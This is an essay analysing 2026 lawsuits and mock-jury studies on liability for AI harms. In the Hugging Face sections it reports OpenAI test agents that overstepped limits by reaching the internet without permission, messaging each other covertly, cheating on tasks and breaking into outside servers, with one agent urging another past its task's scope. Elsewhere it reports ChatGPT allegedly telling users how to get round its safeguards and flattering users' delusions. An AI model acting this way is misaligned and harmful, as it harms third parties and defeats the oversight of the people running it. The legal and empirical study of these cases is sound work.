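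This kind of misuse is a weak defence if the seller could have foreseen it, as a chair maker could foresee that someone would stand on a chair to change a light bulb. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen questions about suicide, since it had trained ChatGPT to answer them by recommending help. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT told Adam he could get information about suicide by saying it was for a story. If they prove that, a jury is unlikely to blame him much for getting around the safeguards.

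The defence could still save OpenAI money, because California juries can divide responsibility between the two sides and reduce the damages to match. If a jury valued the loss at $10 million and held Adam 30% responsible, OpenAI would owe $7 million. A developer that expected this result in every such case would count only 70% of the harm when deciding how much to spend on preventing it.

### Users who hurt someone else

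In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT supported his delusion that she was spying on him and convinced him he was a warrior with a "divine purpose". First County Bank is suing for Adams's estate in the San Francisco proceeding, while Soelberg's estate is suing in federal court.

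This case is hard to classify as either misuse or misalignment. Soelberg committed the crime, but nobody alleges that he set out to use ChatGPT to harm anyone. The plaintiffs allege that the chatbot's flattery helped make him dangerous. The two estates can rely on many of the same conversations, so the litigation could show whether courts protect a user's victim less than the user.

The only reported ruling in the federal case so far is procedural. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the suit because of the state proceeding. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, finding too little overlap between the cases because some of the alleged harms differed, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide whether OpenAI owed a duty to either person who died.

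The North Carolina case involves both delusion and deliberate misuse. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports an allegation that ChatGPT fuelled a woman's false belief that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce. ChatGPT then allegedly wrote her a "personalized plan" for murdering him and getting away with it. The claim about the plan should be easier to litigate, since safeguards are meant to refuse requests for help with a murder. If the plaintiff relied only on ChatGPT's encouragement of her belief, OpenAI could argue that the woman might have reached the same belief without it.

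Most of the suits by strangers concern Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two relatives at home and six people at a school, then herself. OpenAI has admitted banning her ChatGPT account before the attack, and she evaded the ban by opening a second account (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* put the number of claims at 37. The plaintiffs include teachers, students and a principal, who allege that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times 2026, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). The province has also sued OpenAI (Moon 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

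These plaintiffs have unusual evidence about what OpenAI knew. According to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, the *Wall Street Journal* found that OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence, and that its staff had discussed calling the police but decided against it. This evidence would help the plaintiffs show that OpenAI could foresee an attack. It would be less helpful in showing that OpenAI had a duty to report her, which the company denies.

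Some plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter. Under the test that Conway applied to Google, they would have to show that OpenAI actually knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. Knowing that a user had written about violence in June may not amount to knowing about an attack the following February.

The two sides disagree about what ChatGPT did. IT之家 cites a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT advised the user on avoiding OpenAI's content checks and making a gun with a 3D printer. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says that after a series of safety responses, she complained about the new model, said she would switch to another AI tool, and cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. If a jury believed this, OpenAI could argue that stricter safeguards would only have sent her to a competitor sooner.

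OpenAI has also argued that the suits belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. Moving them there could greatly reduce the damages at stake, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. A developer can therefore lower its expected damages by changing where victims sue, without making its model safer.

The suits have made information public even without a ruling on duty. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), a California judge ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT in early December. OpenAI had wanted to keep the excerpts in the complaints sealed, citing privacy, the police investigation and a federal electronic communications statute. Other plaintiffs, regulators and competitors can now examine how ChatGPT's safeguards performed over many months.

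One third-party victim has obtained a court order against OpenAI. A woman who said her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to stalk her sued in April 2026, a day after OpenAI suspended his account. Within a business day, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order was interim, so it is weak evidence that she would win damages, but it shows that a court can act before anyone is injured if the victim already knows who is threatening her and which chatbot he uses.

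### Sexual images on request

In *St. Clair v. xAI*, the plaintiff alleges that xAI's chatbot turned photographs of her into sexually explicit and demeaning images at users' request. She sued only the company, not the users, according to National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (February 2026). Her claims include negligence, public nuisance, violation of her privacy, and all three kinds of product defect. The article reports no ruling on any of them.

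This is misuse in the ordinary sense, but the plaintiff has some advantages over the shooting victims. The chatbot allegedly made the harmful images itself, so xAI cannot easily say that they would have existed without it or that it only supplied information. A safer design is also easy to describe, since a developer can train a model to refuse to undress real people. xAI would therefore find it harder to argue that it had no practical way to prevent the harm.

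St. Clair's injury may be a bigger problem, because product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage, and she alleges humiliation and distress. That is probably why she added claims for invasion of privacy and for intentional infliction of emotional distress, the claim that Garcia lost. St. Clair has a better argument than Garcia that the conduct was directed at her, since she is the person in the pictures, but she must still persuade the court that xAI, and not just its users, acted outrageously.

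### The states' suits

State governments have mostly avoided having to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026) accuses them of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while it helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and made children dependent on it. The state relies on its statute against deceptive and unfair business practices and on public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public.

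Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their complaints share lawyers and long passages of text, but each state filed in its own courts, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. These states too mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. They cite flattery as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them talking, and they object to its collection of children's data.

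A state that sues over deception has to show that the company misled consumers. It can use a suicide or a shooting as an example of what the advertising left out, without proving every link between the chatbot and the death. It also doesn't have to prove that OpenAI owed a duty to the victims of a shooting. This makes the states' suits a more promising way to put pressure on OpenAI than many of the private ones, at least until a court rules on duty.

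Deception claims create a partly wrong incentive, because OpenAI could reduce its exposure to them by making fewer safety promises in its advertising as well as by making its products safer. Public nuisance claims address the danger more directly, because a court can order a defendant to abate a nuisance. But judges would first have to agree that a chatbot people choose to use can interfere with a public right.

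Florida also wants Altman to pay personally, alleging that he chose which features went into ChatGPT. If courts allowed such claims, executives would have a reason to be careful even when their company could afford the damages. No court had yet ruled on the claim, as far as public reports show.

In the October suits, the eight states also warn of "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes against their users' intentions. They cite OpenAI's admissions about a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

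## Lawsuits over AI agents that broke into outside systems

The eight states cite the break-in at Hugging Face as one grievance among many, but it is the main subject of two other suits, one by a nonprofit and one by California. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so these two suits come closer than the chatbot cases to testing liability for misalignment. Neither suit had a publicly reported ruling as of early December 2026.

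### What the agents did

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in May agents running on experimental models began leaving messages for one another in a software library inside the company. Many of these agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they also found a way to reach the internet through the library. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents overloaded the library, and it stopped working. Security staff wiped the messages when they rebuilt it, but the leaders of the rebuild did not know that agents had been using the library to communicate. OpenAI then resumed its tests.

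The tests measured how well models could break into software. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks may have no known solution, but the agents rarely gave up. Agents that were stuck rebuilt the message board and began looking for answers on other companies' computers. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

On 9 July an agent took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing platform, but found nothing useful. Over the next few days agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. The California Attorney General's Office says in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable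 Relief* that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Many had found the right answer days earlier and kept going because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them. Some agents refused to take part. One hesitated because Hugging Face was outside the scope of its task, then carried on after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

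OpenAI and the state disagree about how OpenAI found out. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion. It says it connected the two on 20 July and then notified Hugging Face. According to the state, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Either way, OpenAI did not stop the agents until more than a week after they first got in.

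ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported at the end of July that more organisations were affected than OpenAI had first said. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI details wider security breach after Hugging Face incident* counted four compromised third-party accounts besides Hugging Face. OpenAI's account includes no estimate of the damage in money. Hugging Face's loss presumably consists mainly of staff time spent investigating the attack, repairing servers and replacing credentials, which is small compared with what OpenAI could pay.

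### The nonprofit's suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public-interest law group, sued OpenAI and its foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime statute by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, taking or using data from them, and introducing a "computer contaminant" (roughly, malicious code) (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). It wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

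LASST may have the most trouble on the merits with the word "knowingly." According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. OpenAI's own account partly supports this, since one of its teams saw agents going online without permission in late May. But that does not by itself show that OpenAI knew agents were inside Hugging Face in July.

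LASST also argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz (2026), *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). If a court treated the agents like employees and attributed what they knew to the company, LASST could prove knowledge easily, because the agents wrote down their reasoning as they worked and one described the attack as "arguably unauthorized". As with vicarious liability, though, the court would be making new law.

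LASST also relies on AB 316, a California statute that bars defendants from blaming the AI. The statute removes that defence but does not prove that OpenAI knew anything. It also applies to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", but the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST.

A more basic problem is standing, the right to bring a particular claim. California's computer crime statute lets the owner or lessee of a computer or data sue over an intrusion, and LASST was neither. It probably has to use the state's Unfair Competition Law instead, which allows suits over business practices that break other laws. That would fit its request for a court order, because private plaintiffs cannot win damages under that law.

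A private plaintiff must still have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. LASST could argue that it did this after the attack. OpenAI could reply that LASST spent the time preparing a lawsuit, which doesn't count. If a judge agrees with OpenAI, the case could end without a ruling on who is liable for an agent's conduct.

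### California's suit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can enforce the Unfair Competition Law without showing that the state lost anything. He announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that this appears to be the first suit by a US state over the incident, though the eight states had already mentioned it in theirs. Fifteen states have also demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

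Bonta claims unfair competition and public nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while deliberately leaving out or removing the safeguards it uses in released models. He also alleges that it ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack and broke its own internal policies. In the complaint, he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and unpredictable.

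Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents", according to news reports such as The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). In its complaint, the state traces this figure to OpenAI, which it says admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's opening pages, where the figure appears, do not define losing control, so the cases could include some as serious as the Hugging Face attack and others in which an agent only opened a web page it should not have.

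Outsiders have little evidence to check because OpenAI had published only 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. If the case survives, he can use the court's powers to obtain the rest of what he requested. That material may be more useful to other regulators and future plaintiffs than any penalty.

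OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, added that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The point about other labs suggests that OpenAI was no worse than its competitors, but it may hurt OpenAI as much as it helps, because OpenAI could have foreseen a danger that every major lab had identified.

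### What California could win

Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Bonta also wants civil penalties, which can reach $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law.

The size of the penalty would depend mostly on what the court counted as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control, the maximum would be $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it counted each time a Californian received a misleading safety promise, four million such occasions would bring the maximum to $10 billion. Judges have wide discretion and usually impose much less than the maximum. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about its pelvic mesh implants.

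A penalty of that kind would be a poor measure of the harm. Two developers whose agents did identical damage could owe very different amounts because one had advertised its agent's safety more widely. Giving up profits may also cost OpenAI little, since the model mainly responsible for the attack was for internal research and OpenAI never meant to sell it. Bonta might argue that the research made OpenAI's commercial models more profitable, but he would have trouble quantifying the increase.

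The order to change practices could matter most, and the public nuisance claim is the more direct way to get it.

### How public nuisance works

California's Civil Code defines public nuisance broadly, to include anything that is harmful to health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property, if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time. Courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. Blocked roads and polluted rivers are traditional examples. A public official can ask a court to order whoever is responsible to end the nuisance, without identifying a person who suffered a particular loss.

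Governments have tried to extend this to dangerous products, with mixed results. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for lead paint in homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing the danger. The companies later settled for $305 million. But in 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, reasoning in part that a manufacturer no longer controls a product after selling it.

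That objection is weak against California's claim, because OpenAI was running the agents on its own computers when they attacked. In this respect the case is more like one against a factory whose smoke drifts over a town than one against a drug company whose customers become addicted. It also fits public nuisance better than Florida's suit over ChatGPT does, because that suit concerns a service people choose to use.

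Bonta's harder task is to show that the public was affected, not just Hugging Face and a few other organisations. He argues that another escape could put at risk any product or service that relies on a computer system or an internet connection. OpenAI can answer that this risk has not yet interfered with anyone. To counter this, Bonta points to other attacks by OpenAI's agents on databases of widely used code, websites that the public relies on and foreign governments' health databases. These attacks would help him show that the problem extends beyond one company, but he would still have to show that many people felt the effects.

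He also has to show that the danger continues, since a court cannot order a company to stop something that has already ended. OpenAI says it paused some training, isolated its test computers better and now monitors the written reasoning of capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Bonta says that OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks since July, but the attacks themselves may have happened earlier. Most of the 19 cases OpenAI had published by mid-October dated from May or June. A judge who believed OpenAI had fixed the problem might see no need for an order.

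If Bonta did get an injunction, it could address dangers that damages do not. The court could order OpenAI to take a precaution against a catastrophe too large for the company to pay for, before the catastrophe happened, and could fine the company for disobeying.

The judge's order would have to be specific, however. A court could enforce a requirement to keep test computers off the internet or to have someone watching during tests, but requiring the company to build models with no tendency to escape would be nearly useless, because nobody could tell the company how to comply.

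### Why neither suit relies on negligence or product liability

A negligence claim needs a plaintiff who suffered damage, and neither LASST nor California claims that the agents broke into its own servers. That probably explains their choice of claims more than any weakness in the case that OpenAI was careless. A negligence plaintiff would try to prove much of what Bonta alleges, such as missed warnings and absent monitoring.

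Product liability is also harder to establish because OpenAI never sold the model mainly responsible. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model, but OpenAI says that model was for internal use only. Some of the agents ran on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if that one counts as a product, the copies involved were running inside OpenAI with reduced safeguards, so no sale led to the harm. Florida's suit, by contrast, concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI does supply to the public, and National Law Review reports that the suit includes a strict product liability claim.

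Hugging Face would be the natural plaintiff. It could sue for negligence, though OpenAI might argue that Hugging Face's loss was purely financial. A claim under the computer crime statute would suit it better, because the statute expressly lets a computer's owner recover what it reasonably spent on checking whether an intruder altered or damaged anything. On that claim, Hugging Face would face the same dispute as LASST over what OpenAI "knowingly" did, but its standing would not be in dispute. It generally has three years from the attack, or from discovering the damage, to sue under the statute.

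There are no public reports that Hugging Face has sued. It may have reached a private agreement with OpenAI, or it may think the money it could win is not worth a fight with one of the largest companies in its industry. If victims like it usually don't sue, the lawsuits will come from officials and campaigners, who have to use less direct claims.

### The Medicare breach and Anthropic's incidents

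Other break-ins in 2026 led to even less litigation.

| | Whose systems | What went wrong | Suits known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI) | Hugging Face, a customer of Modal, and others | Agents escaped from a test that OpenAI was not monitoring adequately | LASST and California |
| Medicare breach (OpenAI) | The Australian government | An agent broke into a portal for health data | None by Australia |
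| Four break-ins (Anthropic) | Outside organisations | A test that should have been offline was connected to the internet | None by the organisations affected |

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Bonta probably means this breach when he mentions foreign health databases.

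A damages claim would cover little of what the prime minister objected to. If the effects were minor, the damages would be too, however bad the breach could have been. This leaves open whether courts should award extra damages for a near miss. The victim also did not know for three months that it had a claim, and that delay weakens deterrence.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no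 attempt at concealment in these four cases.

The organisations affected do not appear to have sued. In a broader case, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX in San Francisco on 12 November to halt the development of advanced AI, according to the blogger Hetzscholdt (2026) in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*. Hetzscholdt thinks the nonprofits have credible evidence that AI systems have got around safety controls, but that their claims about threats to humanity's existence are speculative. The nonprofits may have even more trouble than LASST establishing standing, since fear of a future catastrophe is not a loss of money or property.

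Anthropic's cases might be easier for a victim to win than the Hugging Face case, because a jury can understand the mistake of connecting a test to the internet without learning anything about AI. OpenAI, by contrast, can argue that it had tested its closed environment and that the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. That argument is weaker for July than it would have been for May, because by July the agents had already escaped once.

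### Misalignment, careless testing, or both

OpenAI blames both misalignment and the way it tested the agents. It found that they cheated on tasks, persisted when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission and took on goals from one another. Training had made some of this worse by rewarding agents that cheated successfully. OpenAI had also run the test without the protections it gives customers. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

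OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This finding is valuable evidence of factual cause because the developer itself identified the missing precaution and estimated when it would have raised an alert.

The hundredfold drop is weaker evidence of cause than it looks, because its importance depends on the number of runs. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of test runs would lead to an attack without the usual controls and 0.05% with them, and that runs are independent. In 1,000 runs, an attack is almost certain without the controls and has about a 39% chance with them, so the controls would probably have prevented it. In 10,000 runs, an attack is almost certain even with the controls, so a plaintiff could not rely on them alone. The real agents helped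 one another, however, so fewer willing agents might have meant a much less capable group. The monitoring is better evidence, because one alarm could have led staff to stop every run.

OpenAI can reasonably explain why it removed the controls. It runs these tests to learn what its models can do and what safeguards they will need, and a model that holds back will look less dangerous than it is. Making developers liable for every test without safeguards might mean fewer tests. But this does not excuse the lack of monitoring, since monitoring an agent need not stop it from showing what it can do. OpenAI was already monitoring most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs before the attack. A plaintiff could cite this to show that monitoring was practical, without relying on improvements the company made afterwards.

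For these reasons, a court could find OpenAI careless without deciding why the agents behaved as they did. It could also decide a public nuisance claim without settling that question, because it would ask whether OpenAI's testing unreasonably endangers the public.

The cause could still matter when the judge decides what OpenAI must change. If the main problem was poor containment, better isolation and monitoring would deal with it. If training is teaching models to cheat and to cooperate in cheating, those measures would work only until a model learned to get around them, and the Hugging Face agents had already got out of an environment OpenAI had tested. An order aimed at the underlying behaviour would have to change how OpenAI trains its models, and a judge would have little idea what to require.

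## Experiments on how people blame users, developers and AI systems

If one of these suits for damages goes to trial, a jury will usually decide whether the developer was careless, whether that carelessness caused the harm, and how much of the fault belongs to others. Until then, the most direct evidence of how juries might decide comes from experiments in which volunteers read a short scenario about harm involving an AI system and say who was to blame.

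### Three versions of a bank robbery

Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments with British and American volunteers recruited online. In most of the stories, a widely used AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank and takes millions of dollars. Participants rated the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how much each caused the loss, how much each was to blame, and how well each could have foreseen it.

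In the first experiment, 50 people read that a user had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had decided on its own to hack the bank. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. The next experiment varied how much the user had decided.

| Who decided what | People | User: cause / blame / foreseeability | AI: cause / blame / foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|
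| User set the goal and the means | 54 | 82 / 87 / 81 | 62 / 47 / 52 |
| User set the goal, AI chose the means | 56 | 51 / 50 / 42 | 80 / 74 / 69 |
| AI chose the goal and the means | 52 | 48 / 49 / 41 | 78 / 73 / 69 |

(The groups add up to 162 people, but Carro and Lagnado say they recruited 159, so at least one of these figures is wrong.)

The volunteers blamed the user much less when hacking was the AI's idea. Whether the AI was serving the user's goal or its own made no significant difference, although Yao's proposed rules treat an agent that robs a bank for its user differently from one that does it for itself.

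The user in the bottom row only told the AI about his political projects and his hope of raising money for a campaign, and didn't ask it to do anything. It is hard to see what he did wrong, yet his blame rating was 49, so a rating near 50 is weak evidence that a jury would find a user careless.

### The same crime by a person

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles and tested another 160 people. When an AI ordered a man to hack the bank and he obeyed, participants rated his blame at about 87 and the AI's at about 57. When the AI told him only to make money and the hacking was his own idea, they rated his blame at about 94 and the AI's at about 26. In both cases, they also rated the man higher than the AI on cause and foreseeability.

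People judged a human more harshly than an AI for the same act. A man who chose to hack a bank received a rating of 94, while an AI that made the same choice received 74. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse.

By contrast, an earlier study of cars, *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for mistakes, whether the situation was harder for the vehicle or for the human. The results may differ because the bank robber meant to steal, while the drivers meant no harm, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

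It is also unclear what people mean when they say an AI could foresee something. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020), Lima, Cha and colleagues asked 3,315 Americans about harm done by AI systems and robots in medicine and war. Respondents wanted to punish the machines but thought them only slightly aware of what they were doing. But Carro and Lagnado's volunteers gave a foreseeability score of 69 to an AI that chose to hack the bank. Opinions may have changed since people began using chatbots, or people may mean different things by "aware" and "able to foresee".

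### Adding the developer

The fourth experiment added details about the developer's conduct. In the version with a malicious user, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the version with an innocent user, the developer had not done enough security testing, and experts said proper tests could have revealed the problem.

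| Version | People | User: cause / blame / foreseeability | AI: cause / blame / foreseeability | Developer: cause / blame / foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user, developer ignored its tests | 81 | 86 / 88 / 71 | 54 / 49 / 53 | 78 / 78 / 81 |
| Innocent user, developer tested too little | 78 | 38 / 36 / 25 | 73 / 68 / 61 | 82 / 82 / 62 |

Adding the developer cut the innocent user's blame from 50 to 36. It did not reduce the malicious user's blame, and the AI's ratings did not change significantly in either version. The drop for the innocent user is barely statistically significant (p = 0.044) and comes from comparing two groups who read slightly different stories. In the new story, he left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping, which should have increased his blame, so the experiment may understate the effect.

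Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages testing, but the volunteers blamed the developer that had tested too little about as much as the one that had ignored its test results. They did rate the developer that had tested too little as much less able to foresee the theft, which could help it if a jury had to decide specifically whether the harm was foreseeable. The comparison is also imperfect because only one of the two stories had a malicious user.

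Both developers had plainly done something wrong, so the experiment does not show how people would judge a developer that tested its agent thoroughly and was still surprised by what it did. Misalignment cases of that kind are the hardest for a plaintiff to win.

In the last experiment, 160 people read that the AI had two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The story left out the developer. When the AI had chosen to steal, participants rated the tool's blame at 79, the language model's at 70 and the user's at 28. In the same order, their ratings were 78, 69 and 25 for cause, and 64, 57 and 18 for foreseeability. When the user had ordered the theft, participants rated his blame at 93 and that of each part at about 50.

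The innocent user's blame fell even further here than it did when the story included a developer, so his lower score in the developer experiment may have had little to do with people wanting to hold a company responsible. People may blame an innocent user less when there are more parties to blame. The results also hint that if one company supplies a model and another builds it into an agent, jurors may blame the second company slightly more, though the volunteers rated the software, not the firms behind it.

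### Jurors who cannot blame the AI

A real jury cannot assign fault to an AI system. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested what happens to the blame that people would otherwise put on it. They asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors, working alone and online. Each judged two of four accidental harms, all with a loss of $100,000:

- A fan faked recordings of an influencer pretending to be kidnapped, some scammer found them online, and her husband paid a ransom.
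- A man with a kidney condition ended up in hospital after following a friend's advice to fast, which the friend had added to an AI's diet plan.
- An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced long passages for strangers, and the author lost his book deal.
- A restaurant owner asked an AI agent to fix his slow website, and it deleted his neighbour's business records from a server they shared.

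In the first phase, jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that had both developed and deployed it. In the second, they learned that the AI could not be at fault and divided the 100% again among the other three. In the third, they learned how the law turns percentages into money and could revise them again.

About 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. They did so most often in the stories about the leaked novel and the deleted records, where the developer had also contributed to the harm. In all, jurors blamed the AI in 97 of 389 verdicts.

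When jurors could no longer blame the AI, they moved some of its share to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 verdicts (73%), rather than giving it all to the developer. Much of this was rescaling. If a juror removes the AI's 15% and scales up the other shares to total 100%, the victim's and user's percentages rise even if the juror thinks no worse of them. In 26 of the 95 verdicts where this could be calculated (27%), the victim or user gained more than rescaling would explain.

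Nguyen and colleagues call both patterns "blame leakage", which suggests that the developer should have taken all of the AI's share. That would follow if the law treated an AI like an employee, but American courts have not done so yet. About a quarter of the verdicts that blamed the AI came from the kidnapping and diet stories, which the researchers deliberately wrote so that the developer caused nothing. A juror who moved the AI's share to the user in those stories may have been right. The shifts that rescaling cannot explain make up only about 7% of all the verdicts.

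Studies disagree about whether people blame an AI more when it seems human. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between blame and how much jurors thought the AI systems they used could plan or feel. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) found a clearer link. Among 180 people, those who saw more of a mind in an AI assigned more responsibility to it and less to its company. The results may differ because Joo asked about the AI in the story, while Nguyen and colleagues asked about AI systems in daily life. If Joo is right, a company could gain in court by giving a chatbot a human personality. The effect would probably be small, since the AI got only about 8% of the responsibility on average. Plaintiffs such as Garcia have also argued that humanlike features are themselves a defect.

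### What the missing share costs a victim

The effect of a change in fault percentages depends on the state. Most states follow some form of comparative negligence, which reduces a victim's damages by the victim's share of the fault. Many of them also award nothing to a victim whose share reaches 50% or 51%. A few, such as Maryland, keep contributory negligence, under which a victim who is even 1% at fault gets nothing.

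States also differ on what happens when one defendant cannot pay. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any defendant at fault. Some states make a defendant pay the others' shares only if it bears most of the fault.

Three of the mock jurors initially assigned 10% of the blame for the leaked novel to the author, 40% to the developer, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. They then reallocated the AI's 15% in different ways. The table shows how much of his $100,000 loss the author would recover from the developer if the editor had no money.

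| New shares (author / developer / editor) | Each pays its own share | Developer pays for both if at least 51% at fault | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 55 / 35 | $55,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 12 / 47 / 41 | $47,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25 / 30 / 45 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The juror in the middle row only rescaled the shares. The author recovers $8,000 less than under the top-row juror's verdict if each defendant pays its own share, but $43,000 less under the 51% rule, because the developer's share falls below the threshold. Joint and several liability protects the author when blame shifts to an editor who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the author himself. In Maryland he would get nothing from any of these verdicts.

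### Whether jurors adjust the facts to suit the rules

A juror who knows about a threshold might change a percentage to get the victim paid. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues taught some jurors a rule with a threshold and others only rules without one. An on-screen calculator showed everyone what their percentages would mean in dollars.

Few jurors who had learned a rule with a threshold changed their verdicts enough to cross it. Of their 258 verdicts, 10 crossed the threshold, nine of them in the victim's favour. In the comparison group, 3 of 131 verdicts crossed the same thresholds. No single rule had a statistically significant effect, but together the rules increased the share of verdicts on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

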